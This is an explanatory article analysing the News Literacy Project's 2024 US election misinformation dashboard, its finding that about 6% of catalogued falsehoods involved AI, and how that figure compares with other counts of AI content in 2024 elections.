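# The News Literacy Project's 2024 Election Misinformation Dashboard and Its Count of AI Fakes

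## What the dashboard collected and how it sorted falsehoods

The Misinformation Dashboard: Election 2024 is a public catalogue of 941 viral falsehoods about the 2024 US presidential race, 6% of which involved artificial intelligence (AI). The News Literacy Project (NLP), a nonpartisan US nonprofit that teaches people to judge news, began compiling it in July 2023 and stopped soon after the election. Both figures come from NLP's closing review, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. Their meaning depends on which falsehoods NLP included and how its staff sorted them.

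Alan Miller, an investigative reporter at the Los Angeles Times, founded NLP in 2008, and most of its work is with schools. Its goal is for every American student to learn to recognize credible information before leaving high school. Peter Adams, NLP's head of research and design, led the dashboard's development. Dan Evon, who had reported for the fact-checking site Snopes for nearly a decade, contributed many of the entries. In *Top trending misinformation tactics your students should know*, Evon told teachers that the topics of false claims change from day to day but the methods mostly stay the same.

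A fact-check deals with one claim, and fact-checks of election rumours are spread across many websites, so few readers will notice what the rumours have in common. At the dashboard's launch, staff at the News Literacy Project (NLP) argued in *New election misinformation dashboard tracks the trends* that individual fact-checks were not enough. They wanted voters to see the patterns, and they also intended the dashboard for teachers who needed fresh classroom examples, and for journalists and researchers.

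NLP calls this approach "prebunking", which means teaching people the common patterns of false claims before they meet the next one. According to the launch release (News Literacy Project, 2024), the dashboard was meant to do this by making the recurring stories familiar and by pointing out the tactics people use to manufacture "evidence" for them. For example, in a short October 2024 guide, *Five election disinformation trends to expect* (News Literacy Project, 2024), NLP and a partner group told readers that vote totals would jump late on election night because populous urban counties, which traditionally lean Democratic, have far more ballots to count. Someone who knows this can answer a post that presents the jump as fraud. NLP says that research supports prebunking, but its launch release cites no study, and its closing review includes no measure of whether the dashboard helped anyone.

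The News Literacy Project (NLP) began collecting falsehoods more than a year before it opened the dashboard to the public on 22 August 2024 with more than 500 entries. Cohen put the number at more than 550 in *Fake celebrity endorsements become latest weapon in misinformation wars*, a CNN report on the launch. The last data update came on 26 November, according to NLP's *Misinformation Dashboard* (2024). If the closing total of 941 dates from that update, staff added roughly 390 entries in the 14 weeks after the launch, or about 28 a week, compared with about nine a week before it. An approaching election would produce more falsehoods, but it would also make people look harder for them, and NLP does not separate the two effects.

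NLP had promised to continue at least through Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025, but stopped almost eight weeks early, saying the presidential contest was over. The catalogue therefore has nothing from the later part of the transition. The dashboard remains online as an archive. NLP rounds the total up to "nearly 1,000" on its current page for teachers, *Misinformation Dashboard*.

### Which falsehoods got in

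Each dashboard entry is one falsehood, counted once. To qualify, a claim had to be provably false, have circulated online as a viral rumour, and concern the presidential election. This covered claims about the candidates and the voting process, but not about races for Congress or state office.

According to NLP's election page, *Election 2024*, staff found such claims by watching viral content on social media and following fact-checking organisations, news outlets and journalists who cover misinformation. Members of the public could also submit missing false claims through a form that NLP advertised in its blog series on the dashboard, *Track the trends*. NLP said it aimed to list every example "we could find". The dashboard is therefore a record of what NLP and the fact-checkers it followed noticed, not a random sample of election falsehoods, and nobody knows how many they missed.

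NLP left out false and misleading claims by the candidates themselves, a large exclusion because they had some of the biggest audiences in the race. Its published rule is unclear about whether the dashboard included falsehoods that a candidate repeated and ordinary accounts also shared. In the week of the launch, for example, Donald Trump shared a collage on his platform Truth Social that suggested a surge of support from Taylor Swift fans. Cohen reported that some of the pictures showed signs of AI generation.

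The threshold for "viral" and the test for AI use also matter a good deal for interpreting the AI share, but neither is available. Staff may have run detection software, judged by eye or accepted a fact-checker's verdict. NLP directs readers to a text on the dashboard called "Where we get our data" for its method. Its press releases, blog posts and closing review do not give either rule.

The bar for "viral" seems to have been low. The News Literacy Project wrote in September 2024 that any rumour in the dashboard might have been seen, liked or shared hundreds, thousands or even millions of times. Its example at the high end was a false story that the United States had accidentally sent Ukraine $6.9 billion in aid, which had 8.3 million views on X. A rumour with a few hundred views would add the same amount to the total. The project did not measure how often people shared the posts or mark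 whether an entry belonged to an organised campaign, Russian or otherwise. It offered the underlying data to anyone who asked.

### Themes, types and the AI tag

Staff sorted the entries by theme (what the falsehood was about) and by type (how it deceived). These categories match the two halves of NLP's prebunking plan. Staff separately noted whether AI had played a part.

The themes cover the candidates, their policies and the election itself, and each is divided into narrower stories. The most common story was that a candidate was unfit for office because they were too old, not clever enough or drunk. Claims that exaggerated a candidate's popularity with fake crowds and endorsements made up nearly 20% of the final catalogue. Falsehoods about the integrity of the election made up about 15% of the catalogue the day before the vote, according to the News Literacy Project's *Track the trends*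 of 4 November, the last post in the blog series. The project split these into interference with the election, interference with voters and the eligibility of candidates. The most common rumour among them was that noncitizens were voting.

The types are three: tricks of context, fabricated content and manipulated content.

A trick of context takes something real and presents it so that its meaning changes. In a general teaching graphic, the News Literacy Project's *Tricks of Context*, NLP distinguishes four versions:

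- False context puts genuine media in an entirely new setting, as when someone posts a photograph of a concert crowd and calls it a campaign rally.
- Stolen satire passes a joke off as fact. Voice actors made realistic parodies of Kamala Harris, for example, which other people then posted as genuine.
- Misrepresentation uses accurate facts or genuine pictures misleadingly, such as a correct statistic that hides a longer trend.
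- Selective edits cut away the part of a clip that a viewer would need in order to understand it.

In its posts on the dashboard, NLP uses at least the first term in the same sense as the graphic, though the graphic is not the dashboard's own codebook. NLP names false context as the most common of these tricks. Misrepresentation fits the "provably false" rule a little awkwardly, since the statistic in such a post may be correct and only the conclusion drawn from it has to be false.

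Fabricated content is invented outright. It includes made-up quotations, wholly AI-generated images and what NLP calls sheer assertion, a false claim posted with no evidence. For example, hours before the June 2024 debate between Trump and Joe Biden, an X account claimed in a post marked "BREAKING" that CNN would delay its broadcast by a minute or two to edit the footage. The account provided no document, picture or named source, and the post drew more than two million views.

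Like a trick of context, manipulated content starts from something real, but its maker alters the original. Makers most often altered T-shirts, signs and the captions on television news. Chopra (2024), in *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake*, described altered photographs of Bruce Springsteen in a shirt reading "Keep America Trumpless" and of the actor Ryan Reynolds in an anti-Trump shirt.

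NLP uses "tactic" both for a whole type of falsehood and for a single method within a type, so two of its statements look contradictory. Shortly before the election, the News Literacy Project's *Experts* called tricks of context by far the most used tactic, at about 44% of entries. The closing review ranked sheer assertion first, with 147 entries, or just under 16%. Both can be true because the 44% covers every kind of trick with context, while sheer assertion is one of several methods of fabricating content and had more entries than any other single method.

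Two terms from the wider debate do not correspond to the categories in this scheme. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheap fake is a misleading use or edit of media that needs no AI, such as an old photo with a false caption or a slowed-down video. Writers differ on how much the second term covers. NLP's pre-election release equates cheap fakes with tricks of context, but Adams, in CBS News' *Misinformation is a danger in the 2024 election*, also counted simple manipulations. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, use the term for media with unrelated origins and for conventional video editing. One of their examples is a clip of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi from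 which an editor had cut the word "not", so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The wider usage makes more sense here, because doctoring a photograph, like writing a false caption, does not require AI. The two terms together still do not cover everything in the catalogue, because a sheer assertion need not involve any media.

The AI tag is separate from the types because AI content can fall under several of them. An AI-generated picture of Trump praying in a church is fabricated content. Under NLP's definitions, a real video of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it would be manipulated content, and an AI parody reposted without its satire label would be a trick of context. The breakdown by type therefore doesn't show the AI share. The AI share is also not quite the share of deepfakes, since an AI image of an invented crowd of supporters doesn't attribute words or actions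 to a real person.

### The first entry: Lady Gaga "endorses" Trump

The catalogue's first entry is a post from an ordinary Instagram account on 2 July 2023. It appeared to be a screenshot from Truth Social and showed the singer Lady Gaga smiling behind a lectern with a "TRUMP 2024" sign. In the caption, she was "proud to announce" her endorsement.

Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2023), from later that week, traced the picture with a reverse image search. Jim Watson, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took the original on 2 November 2020 at a drive-in rally in Pittsburgh. Gaga was there to speak for Biden, and the sign on the lectern carried his name and Harris's. Someone had replaced the sign, written the caption and made the result look like a Truth Social post. Lead Stories found no evidence that Gaga had an account there. The page under her name had no posts and 23 followers.

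The claim meets all of NLP's published inclusion rules. It concerned the presidential race, it came from someone other than a candidate, and the original photograph proves it false. It belongs with the fake endorsements and snubs that inflate or deflate a candidate's popularity. That group had grown to 70 when Chopra wrote about it in September 2024.

The type is harder to decide. The altered photograph points to manipulated content, but the endorsement in the caption is an invented quotation, which counts as fabricated content. Evon's article for teachers has a further category, impostor content, for fake social media posts like this one, but the dashboard does not use it. NLP labelled the post "Manipulated content" on the basis of the picture, and its public descriptions of the scheme give no general rule for mixed cases. Other mixed entries may have been labelled fabricated instead, so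 the boundary between the two types is not sharp.

The News Literacy Project describes a doctored photograph and Lead Stories describes a digital alteration, but neither mentions AI. The post is a cheap fake in the wider sense, since it combines an old news photograph with a new sign and a few lines of false text.

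## How many of the catalogued falsehoods used AI

On 26 September 2024, the News Literacy Project reported that 45 of the 672 entries then in the dashboard, or 7%, involved content made with AI. Shortly before the election, the dashboard had more than 800 entries and the AI share was about 6%. The share was still 6% when the catalogue closed with 941 entries.

NLP's closing review does not give the final number of AI entries, but its rounded figure of 6% of 941 implies 52 to 61. The dashboard already had 45 in September. Assuming staff did not revise earlier tags, 7 to 16 of the last 269 entries used AI, or roughly 3% to 6%, compared with the 18 expected at the September rate. That would mean the AI share did not rise as the vote approached, and it probably fell a little.

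One plausible reason is that the subject of the falsehoods changed. The News Literacy Project saw a spike in false claims about voting in the last days of the campaign, and many of these recycled rumours from 2020 or showed ordinary election procedures out of context. *'AI slop'*, a newsletter for teachers that the project published in the same period, debunked two typical examples that didn't need AI: a doctored logo of the voting-machine company Dominion, which had first circulated in 2020, and a video of former President Jimmy Carter celebrating his 100th birthday, which people shared as footage of him voting for Harris. The project does not break down the AI share by theme, so this explanation is a guess.

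News sites later repeated the 6% figure but gave less exact totals for the catalogue. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) put it at nearly 1,000 examples, as NLP does, while Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good, Research Finds* wrongly put it at more than 1,000. Both drew on a Financial Times story. VICE added that the 6% "didn't fool anybody", but NLP did not measure whether anyone believed the posts.

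### What the AI entries showed

In September, most of the AI content in the dashboard consisted of wholly invented images of Trump, Biden or Harris. Some flattered the candidate, such as pictures of Biden in military fatigues. Others smeared the candidate, such as pictures of Harris in communist dress or Trump under arrest. Still others falsely showed candidates with other people, such as Trump among Black voters, or Trump and Harris each posing with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In its closing review, the News Literacy Project also mentioned videos with cloned voices and deepfakes that altered people's facial movements, but gave no count for any of these forms.

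A large majority of the catalogued falsehoods did not use AI. The 147 sheer assertions alone, such as the invented report that CNN would delay its debate broadcast, outnumbered the AI entries by more than two to one. Claims that exaggerated a candidate's popularity were about three times as common as AI content, although some entries, such as AI pictures of imaginary crowds, belong to both groups.

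Just before the election, about 44% of the dashboard's more than 800 entries, or more than 350, used tricks of context. That share is smaller than the News Literacy Project suggested at the launch in August, when it wrote that "the vast majority" of misinformation relied on such tricks. The most common single method was sheer assertion, at about 16%, so the 44% must include at least three different tricks.

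People often used several methods to tell the same false story, and AI was only one of them. Those who wanted Harris to seem drunk or unintelligent took short clips from her speeches, slowed down real video until her words sounded slurred, or passed off voice actors' parodies as genuine. Some made up quotations, such as "the problem of solving a problem is not a problem". According to the News Literacy Project, made-up quotations and unsupported assertions were far more common than AI-generated images.

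### The "seven times" ratio

According to a widely repeated comparison, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in the 2024 US election. The comparison comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They credit the finding to the News Literacy Project (NLP) but show no calculation. Their source is probably NLP's release from just before the vote. In it, NLP put tricks of context, which it noted are sometimes called cheap fakes, at about 44% of entries and AI at about 6%. Dividing 44 by 6 gives a little over seven.

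If the ratio comes from there, its 44% leaves out manipulated content, such as the photographs of celebrities in altered T-shirts, which are cheap fakes in the wider sense of the term. PolitiFact defines the term more narrowly, as authentic content that someone has deceptively edited without AI. That definition would exclude an unedited old video with a false caption, although false captions are the most common trick in the dashboard.

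The 44% also includes some items that are not fakes. For instance, NLP applied the "tricks of context" label to posts that used misleading statistics to argue that noncitizens could vote. A few AI items, such as reposted parodies, may be counted in both the AI share and the 44%.

A wider definition of "cheap fake" would raise the ratio, but to less than 13 to 1. Sheer assertions and AI content together make up about 22% of the final catalogue. The ratio would reach 13 to 1 only if every remaining entry were a cheap fake, and some of those entries are made-up quotations. The dashboard supports the claim that cheap fakes were several times as common as AI content, but NLP's categories are too coarse to establish that they were seven times as common.

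### Real pictures that people called AI

Some of the dashboard's entries involve only an accusation that AI was used. When large crowds turned out for Harris in August 2024, posts claimed that pictures of them were AI-generated. In *Donald Trump is wrong*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Czopek (2024) traced the claims about the best-known picture, which showed supporters around Harris's plane near Detroit on 7 August. Blogs questioned the rally photos within two days. On 10 August, accounts on X argued that reflections on the plane proved there was no crowd, and the commentator Chuck Callesto called the picture a fake in a post that soon had 14.4 million views. Trump repeated the claim on Truth Social the next day.

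Thousands of people had attended, and journalists had photographed the same scene. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the picture through two detection models and found no sign of AI. NLP excludes candidates' own claims from the dashboard, a rule that would keep out Trump's post but not Callesto's.

The next month a photograph appeared of eight members of a family named Walz in pro-Trump shirts. CBS News reported that they were distant cousins of Harris's running mate, Tim Walz. Some posts dismissed the picture as AI because the hands looked wrong, but Lead Stories (2024) found that the supposed irregularities were absent from a better-quality original. An AI-generated image of Trump among people in "Walz's for Trump" shirts was also circulating. A parody account's post of it received millions of views, according to the television station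 KGW, whose fact-checkers noticed that one woman in the image had too many fingers.

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage people gain by dismissing real images or recordings as AI fakes. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018, according to NPR's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was* (2024). Trump gave a more typical example when he falsely said that a video montage of his gaffes was AI-generated. Such accusations contain no AI content, so the entries about crowds and cousins presumably do not count towards the 6%, though NLP does not say so.

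NLP said in its pre-election release that AI's greater impact had been on people's willingness to trust what they saw online, and Evon wrote of a "prevailing belief" that nobody could tell what was real. NLP supports this view with the examples above, but it gives no count of false accusations and no survey of trust, and a catalogue of posts could not measure trust.

*Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024) examined a random sample of 300 posts that discussed the election and mentioned AI. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that works on extremism and disinformation. Users who judged whether content was authentic were wrong 52% of the time, and they mistook real content for AI more often than the reverse. But these people were already arguing about AI, so the result does not show how common the mistake was among voters. The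 study also has no earlier period for comparison, and it is careless in places, giving both 13% and 58% for how often users who misjudged content had tried detection tools or amateur verification.

Experiments give clearer evidence on the narrower question of whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes studies in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, and some then read a false denial from the politician calling the story misinformation. The denials increased support for the politician when people read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective against video. In one study, according to Brookings, 44% of those who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the denial. The denials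 did not reduce general trust in the media.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find an effect for video. The researchers showed 182 people, mostly students and recruited through German-language channels, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants who then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership more than one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. The study had no comparison group without a statement, so part of the gap may come from the apology lowering ratings. As in the American study, the false claim had no direct effect on trust in the media.

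Politicians can therefore gain from calling real evidence fake, at least in some settings. NLP also claims that AI damaged trust in general, and that this damage mattered more than the fakes. That may be right, but NLP's own material does not show it.

### What could push the 6% up or down

No full record of AI use in the election exists to check the dashboard against. Four months after the vote, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections, we’re still working*, pointed to the lack of comprehensive data. The most anyone can do is judge which way each weakness in the count probably biases it.

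Undetected AI makes the figure too low. A fake that everyone takes for a real photograph never enters the catalogue, and one that staff recognise as false but attribute to ordinary editing software enters without the AI tag. Kapoor and Narayanan found the opposite mistake in WIRED's database of AI in elections, which had listed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. Detection software can't reliably settle such cases. Jacobs and colleagues describe a widely seen screenshot in which a detection tool gave an image of a Harris rally a 92% chance of being artificial. The photograph was real, so either the tool was wrong or someone had given it a different picture. NLP has published no error rate for its tags, but missed fakes seem more likely than false alarms because convincing fakes are hard to notice.

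AI-written text is even harder to spot, which also makes the figure too low. Readers can't tell from a two-line rumour whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. By October 2024 the company NewsGuard had identified 1,075 unreliable news and information sites with AI-generated content, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2024). It is unknown how many election rumours began on these sites. If chatbots wrote a tenth of the sheer assertions in the dashboard, the AI share would rise from 6% to about 7.5%. That increase may not matter much, because writing a false sentence takes no skill.

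Counting every entry equally could have a large effect. In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a mock campaign ad with a clone of Harris's voice. His post had more than 123 million views within days (Swenson, 2024, *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*). The fake CNN report had about a sixtieth of that audience, but the two count equally if both are in the dashboard.

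Weighting by views could therefore raise the AI share substantially, or lower it if most AI images had small audiences. NLP has not published the view counts needed to work out which. Views are also a poor measure of deception. The video's creator had labelled it a parody, though Musk's post did not mention this, and the newsletter Indicator doubted that anyone believed Harris had really called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet".

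A catalogue of public online rumours leaves out private messages and telephone calls. In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated Biden, according to the Munich Security Conference. News coverage made those calls famous, but a similar message in a closed chat group might leave no public trace. Rumours made without AI also spread privately, so there is no way to tell whether counting private messages and calls would raise or lower the AI share.

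Fact-checkers' choices could also bias the figure in either direction. AI was a new worry in 2024, and NLP had made tracking it one of the dashboard's goals, so staff and journalists may have looked harder for AI fakes than for old rumours, which would make 6% too high. But fact-checkers have little reason to examine an AI image that is obviously a joke, and much political AI content was of this kind. A catalogue of falsehoods should exclude jokes, but excluding them makes it a poor measure of how much AI content people saw.

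The dashboard excludes candidates' own claims, which probably raises the share of entries that used AI. Trump did share AI images, but candidates spread most of their falsehoods by talking, so including their speeches and interviews would mostly add entries without AI.

The percentage also depends on which entries are included in the total. Sheer assertions offer no picture or recording as evidence, so a question about fake media should leave them out. That reduces the total from 941 to 794, and the roughly 56 AI entries make up 7% of it. The share rises only slightly because most of the remaining entries are real material with a false description. If these tricks of context still made up 44% of the dashboard at the end, excluding them too leaves about 380 entries for which somebody had to make or alter something: doctored pictures, invented quotations and AI media. If all the AI entries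 are in this group, they make up about 15% of it, compared with about 6% of the whole dashboard.

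## What other counts of AI content in the 2024 elections found

Researchers who classified social media images in bulk estimated that 12% of those on X and 5% of those on Instagram were AI-generated. They counted every image that seemed AI-generated, including jokes and illustrations, whereas the 6% in the News Literacy Project's dashboard is a share of falsehoods. Journalists and academics also kept lists of AI incidents, and Meta and a network of European fact-checkers published figures for how much of the misinformation they had checked involved AI.

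### Images and posts on X

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.7 million posts about the election and about 2.5 million images, all from July to September 2024. The posts came from an existing dataset, collected by searching X for keywords about candidates and events. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, whether each image was AI-generated, yes or no. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images, and 12.3% of those answers were yes. A separate text classifier labelled 1.4% of the posts as AI-written.

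The researchers first tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others, and it scored an F1 of 0.96. F1 combines the share of AI images that a classifier catches with the share of its "AI" verdicts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The great majority of images on X were not AI-generated, so GPT-4o had many more chances to flag a real image by mistake there than in the evenly split test.

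Suppose GPT-4o catches 96% of AI images and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, which would give an F1 score of 0.96 on the test. If p is the true share of AI images on X, the model would flag a share of 0.96p + 0.04(1 − p). If that share is 12.3%, p is about 9%. Out of 1,000 images, the model would catch about 86 of the 90 AI images and wrongly flag about 36 of the other 910. Roughly three in ten of its "AI" labels would be wrong, compared with one in 25 on the test.

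Chen and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately, and other combinations of the two would give the same test score. The true share would be about 4% if GPT-4o caught every AI image but wrongly flagged 8.3% of the others, and about 13% if it never flagged a real image but missed 7.7% of the AI ones. This range assumes that the model did as well on election posts as on the test. The real pictures in the test came from a general collection of web images, and political posts may contain more edited photographs and campaign graphics that look artificial.

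The text figure is even weaker. The researchers trained their text classifier on genuine posts about the 2020 election, most of them written before AI writing tools were common, and on imitations of those posts by four language models. The classifier also scored 0.96, but if it wrongly flagged just 1.4% of human-written posts, it would produce the entire 1.4% figure even if the data contained no AI-written posts. It could also have missed AI text in a style unlike the imitations.

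The researchers did not check whether any image was misleading, so even a perfect count of AI images would not show how many were. A false picture posted by a thousand accounts could also add a thousand images to the X data but only one entry to the dashboard.

According to Chen and colleagues, 10% of "image sharers" accounted for 80% of the AI images. "Image sharers" must mean everyone who posted an image of any kind. About 88,000 accounts posted a total of roughly 275,000 AI images. If the 10% referred only to those accounts, the other 79,000 would have posted about 55,000 AI images, which is less than one each. The 10% was therefore about 38,000 accounts, or more than 40% of those that posted any AI images. The researchers note that fake news was far more concentrated in 2016, when 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of it.

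They also looked at the 128 most influential sharers of AI images, ranked by how many such posts each had made and how often other users reposted them. Of these accounts, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. More than 80% paid for X's premium subscription, which gives posts priority in replies and searches. These accounts also scored higher on a measure of automated behaviour than other users who posted AI images. The study's data end five weeks before the vote.

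### Images and memes on Instagram

*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a lower share on Instagram. The researchers collected 239,526 election images from 5 April to 9 August 2024 through CrowdTangle, a Meta research tool, and used an OpenAI detector to identify AI images. About 5.2% of the images were AI-generated. Among 139 accounts chosen for their number of posts or likes, the share was 8.4%.

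Many of these images were clearly not meant as evidence. One showed Trump on a film poster in the style of *Back to the Future*. Another put Biden's head on a cyborg, with a caption about preparing him for the debate.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what made images popular, so they compared likes and comments, controlling for each account's number of followers. Memes attracted more of both than other images, while AI images that were not memes attracted fewer. AI memes did better than those two effects together would predict, but only 15.3% of memes were AI-generated.

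These results are correlations, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that popular accounts may simply use more AI. It is also unclear whether counting images overstates or understates the attention AI content received. Ordinary AI images got less engagement, which suggests that counting overstates it, but the higher share of AI images among leading accounts suggests the opposite.

Neither measurement is precise enough to show that AI images were more than twice as common on X as on Instagram. Two research assistants checked 500 of the Instagram images by hand and found the automated labels about 85% to 92% accurate, depending on the label. If the AI labels were 92% accurate, 8% of them were wrong, which is more than the 5.2% of images that the tool flagged. The true share could then be anywhere from about 3%, if every flagged image was a mistake, to 13%, if every mistake was a missed AI image.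 The range for X is almost the same. The two studies also used different detectors and mostly covered different months.

### Lists of AI incidents

WIRED magazine kept a list of notable uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In 22 cases, candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those the apparent aim was to improve their material rather than to mislead anyone. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. The other non-deceptive cases included parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers by mistake, and AI-generated presenters that journalists in Venezuela used to avoid government retaliation.

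For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, for example, was a recording that an impersonator could have made. This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for these deceptions, but it does not show that AI made no difference to the people behind them. The magician who made the Biden recording said that it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to *'Not the AI election'*, PolitiFact's review of the campaign (Tuquero, 2024). Paying a few hundred dollars per fake would add up for someone who wanted hundreds of them.

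Such lists can wrongly include staged videos. In September 2024 a woman claimed on camera that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Tuquero reported that the story was invented but that the video was not AI. Its makers had used an actor, and analysts tied it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. This appears to be the video that WIRED's list wrongly marked as AI-generated. In the TIME article *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, Chow (2024) also mentioned the video in a passage on political deepfakes and noted that it had been viewed millions of times. People who expect AI fakes may assume that any polished fake was made with AI.

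Researchers at Purdue University built a larger database of political deepfakes, with more than 500 incidents by late October 2024. Christina Walker, one of the researchers, told Chow that most were satire, education or political commentary rather than attempts to deceive. According to Tuquero, satire was the most common purpose, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment.

But a creator's purpose does not determine how viewers understand a deepfake. Walker described how someone might post a clearly labeled deepfake, only for another user to share it as real "twenty retweets later". This can begin with a repost that drops the label, as Musk's repost of the Harris parody did. A database that classifies deepfakes by their creators' purpose will therefore count as harmless some that later misled viewers.

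These lists contain only AI cases, so nobody can use them to calculate AI's share of election propaganda. WIRED's 78 cases would be about 8% of the total if there were 1,000 notable pieces of election propaganda in 2024, but less than 0.1% if there were 100,000. The lists are useful for comparing AI cases with one another, for example to see how many were deceptive. Their length depends heavily on where the compilers looked and what they considered worth including. A list by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, had 133 entries from elections worldwide, more than WIRED's but far fewer than Purdue's.

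The best-known European figure has the same problem, because it comes from a search for AI cases rather than a count of all propaganda. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*. Stockwell told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that his team had monitored published material about uses of AI in the British election. VICE, however, wrote that the institute had analysed "all the propaganda churned out" during the European elections and narrowed it down to these 27 items, which would make them a tiny share of a known total.

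Stockwell told Parliament that AI accounted for little misleading content compared with other falsehoods, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, but he gave no number for those other falsehoods. He also said there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Most of the viral AI fakes in the British election came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to *AI disinformation*, an article in The Strategist by the Turing Institute's research team.

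A low count can also hide serious harm to the people involved. Deepfake pornography of female British politicians distressed them, and Stockwell warned that more of it could discourage women from standing for office.

The Turing Institute team found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17%, TechInformed reported. An election with one AI fake counts the same as one with thousands, so this figure measures how widely AI use had spread, not how much there was. In a later report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the team found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in earlier elections. It still called the US volumes moderate, but the difference makes the European count of 27 a poor guide to the American race.

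### What Meta and fact-checkers counted

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its own figure four weeks after the US election. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that ratings on AI content about "elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers the periods around major elections in the US, India, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, the UK, France, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, as well as the European Parliament election. Meta's outside fact-checking partners made the ratings, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

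This percentage measures AI content on elections, politics and social topics against a total that seems to include misinformation on every subject, including health. If a quarter of the total was about those topics, for example, less than 1% of the total would be less than 4% of that quarter. Meta gave neither the number of ratings nor a figure for any single country, so it is impossible to calculate the American share. Meta also had an interest in showing that its safeguards had worked.

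Clegg also said that in the month before the US election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two candidates for vice president, which suggests considerable interest in political AI images. Some users probably asked several times, many may have wanted a joke, and anyone could try another company's tool. The number measures attempts, so it cannot be compared with the number of fakes in circulation.

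The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checkers, provides a clearer percentage. Its *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024) reports that 34 organisations in the network published 1,750 fact-checking articles in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament election. Of these, 67 (4%) dealt with AI-generated content, the same share as in May. One of the 67 concerned a video with a cloned voice that imitated a respected news agency and claimed that football's governing body had banned Slovak flags from Euro 2024.

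Of these figures, EDMO's is the most comparable to the dashboard's 6%, because both are shares of false stories that fact-checkers considered worth examining. But the European articles covered all subjects, from climate change to the war in Ukraine, and EDMO would count a fake twice if two organisations debunked it. EDMO also relied on a questionnaire, so each organisation decided for itself what counted as AI content.

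Fact-checkers in South Asia also saw far more conventional fakes than AI ones. Kapoor and Narayanan report that one fact-checker in India reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and that cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

PolitiFact's review of the American campaign agrees with the dashboard, but it is based on the judgement of journalists who had checked claims about the campaign all year, not on a count. Tuquero wrote that the viral falsehoods relied mostly on familiar techniques, such as text posts and images out of context, and that many of the misleading videos and pictures were cheap fakes. The AI content that spread furthest tended to support stories that were already popular. For example, the false claim by Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio,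 were eating pets spread without AI, and people then filled social media with AI images on the theme.

### Why the percentages differ

| Figure | Collection | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 941 falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's dashboard | Viral falsehoods about the US presidential race that involved AI |
| 12.3% | About 2.2 million election images on X (Chen and colleagues) | Images that GPT-4o classified as AI, whether or not they were misleading |
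| 5.2% | 239,526 election images on Instagram (Chang and colleagues) | Images that a detection tool classified as AI, whether or not they were misleading |
| Under 1% | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms around major elections (Clegg) | AI content about politics and social topics, as a share of misinformation that seems to cover all subjects |
| 4% | 1,750 European fact-checking articles from June 2024 (EDMO) | Articles about AI content on any subject |
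| 27 cases | Viral AI fakes in the UK, EU and French elections (IET) | A number of AI cases, with no total to compare it with |

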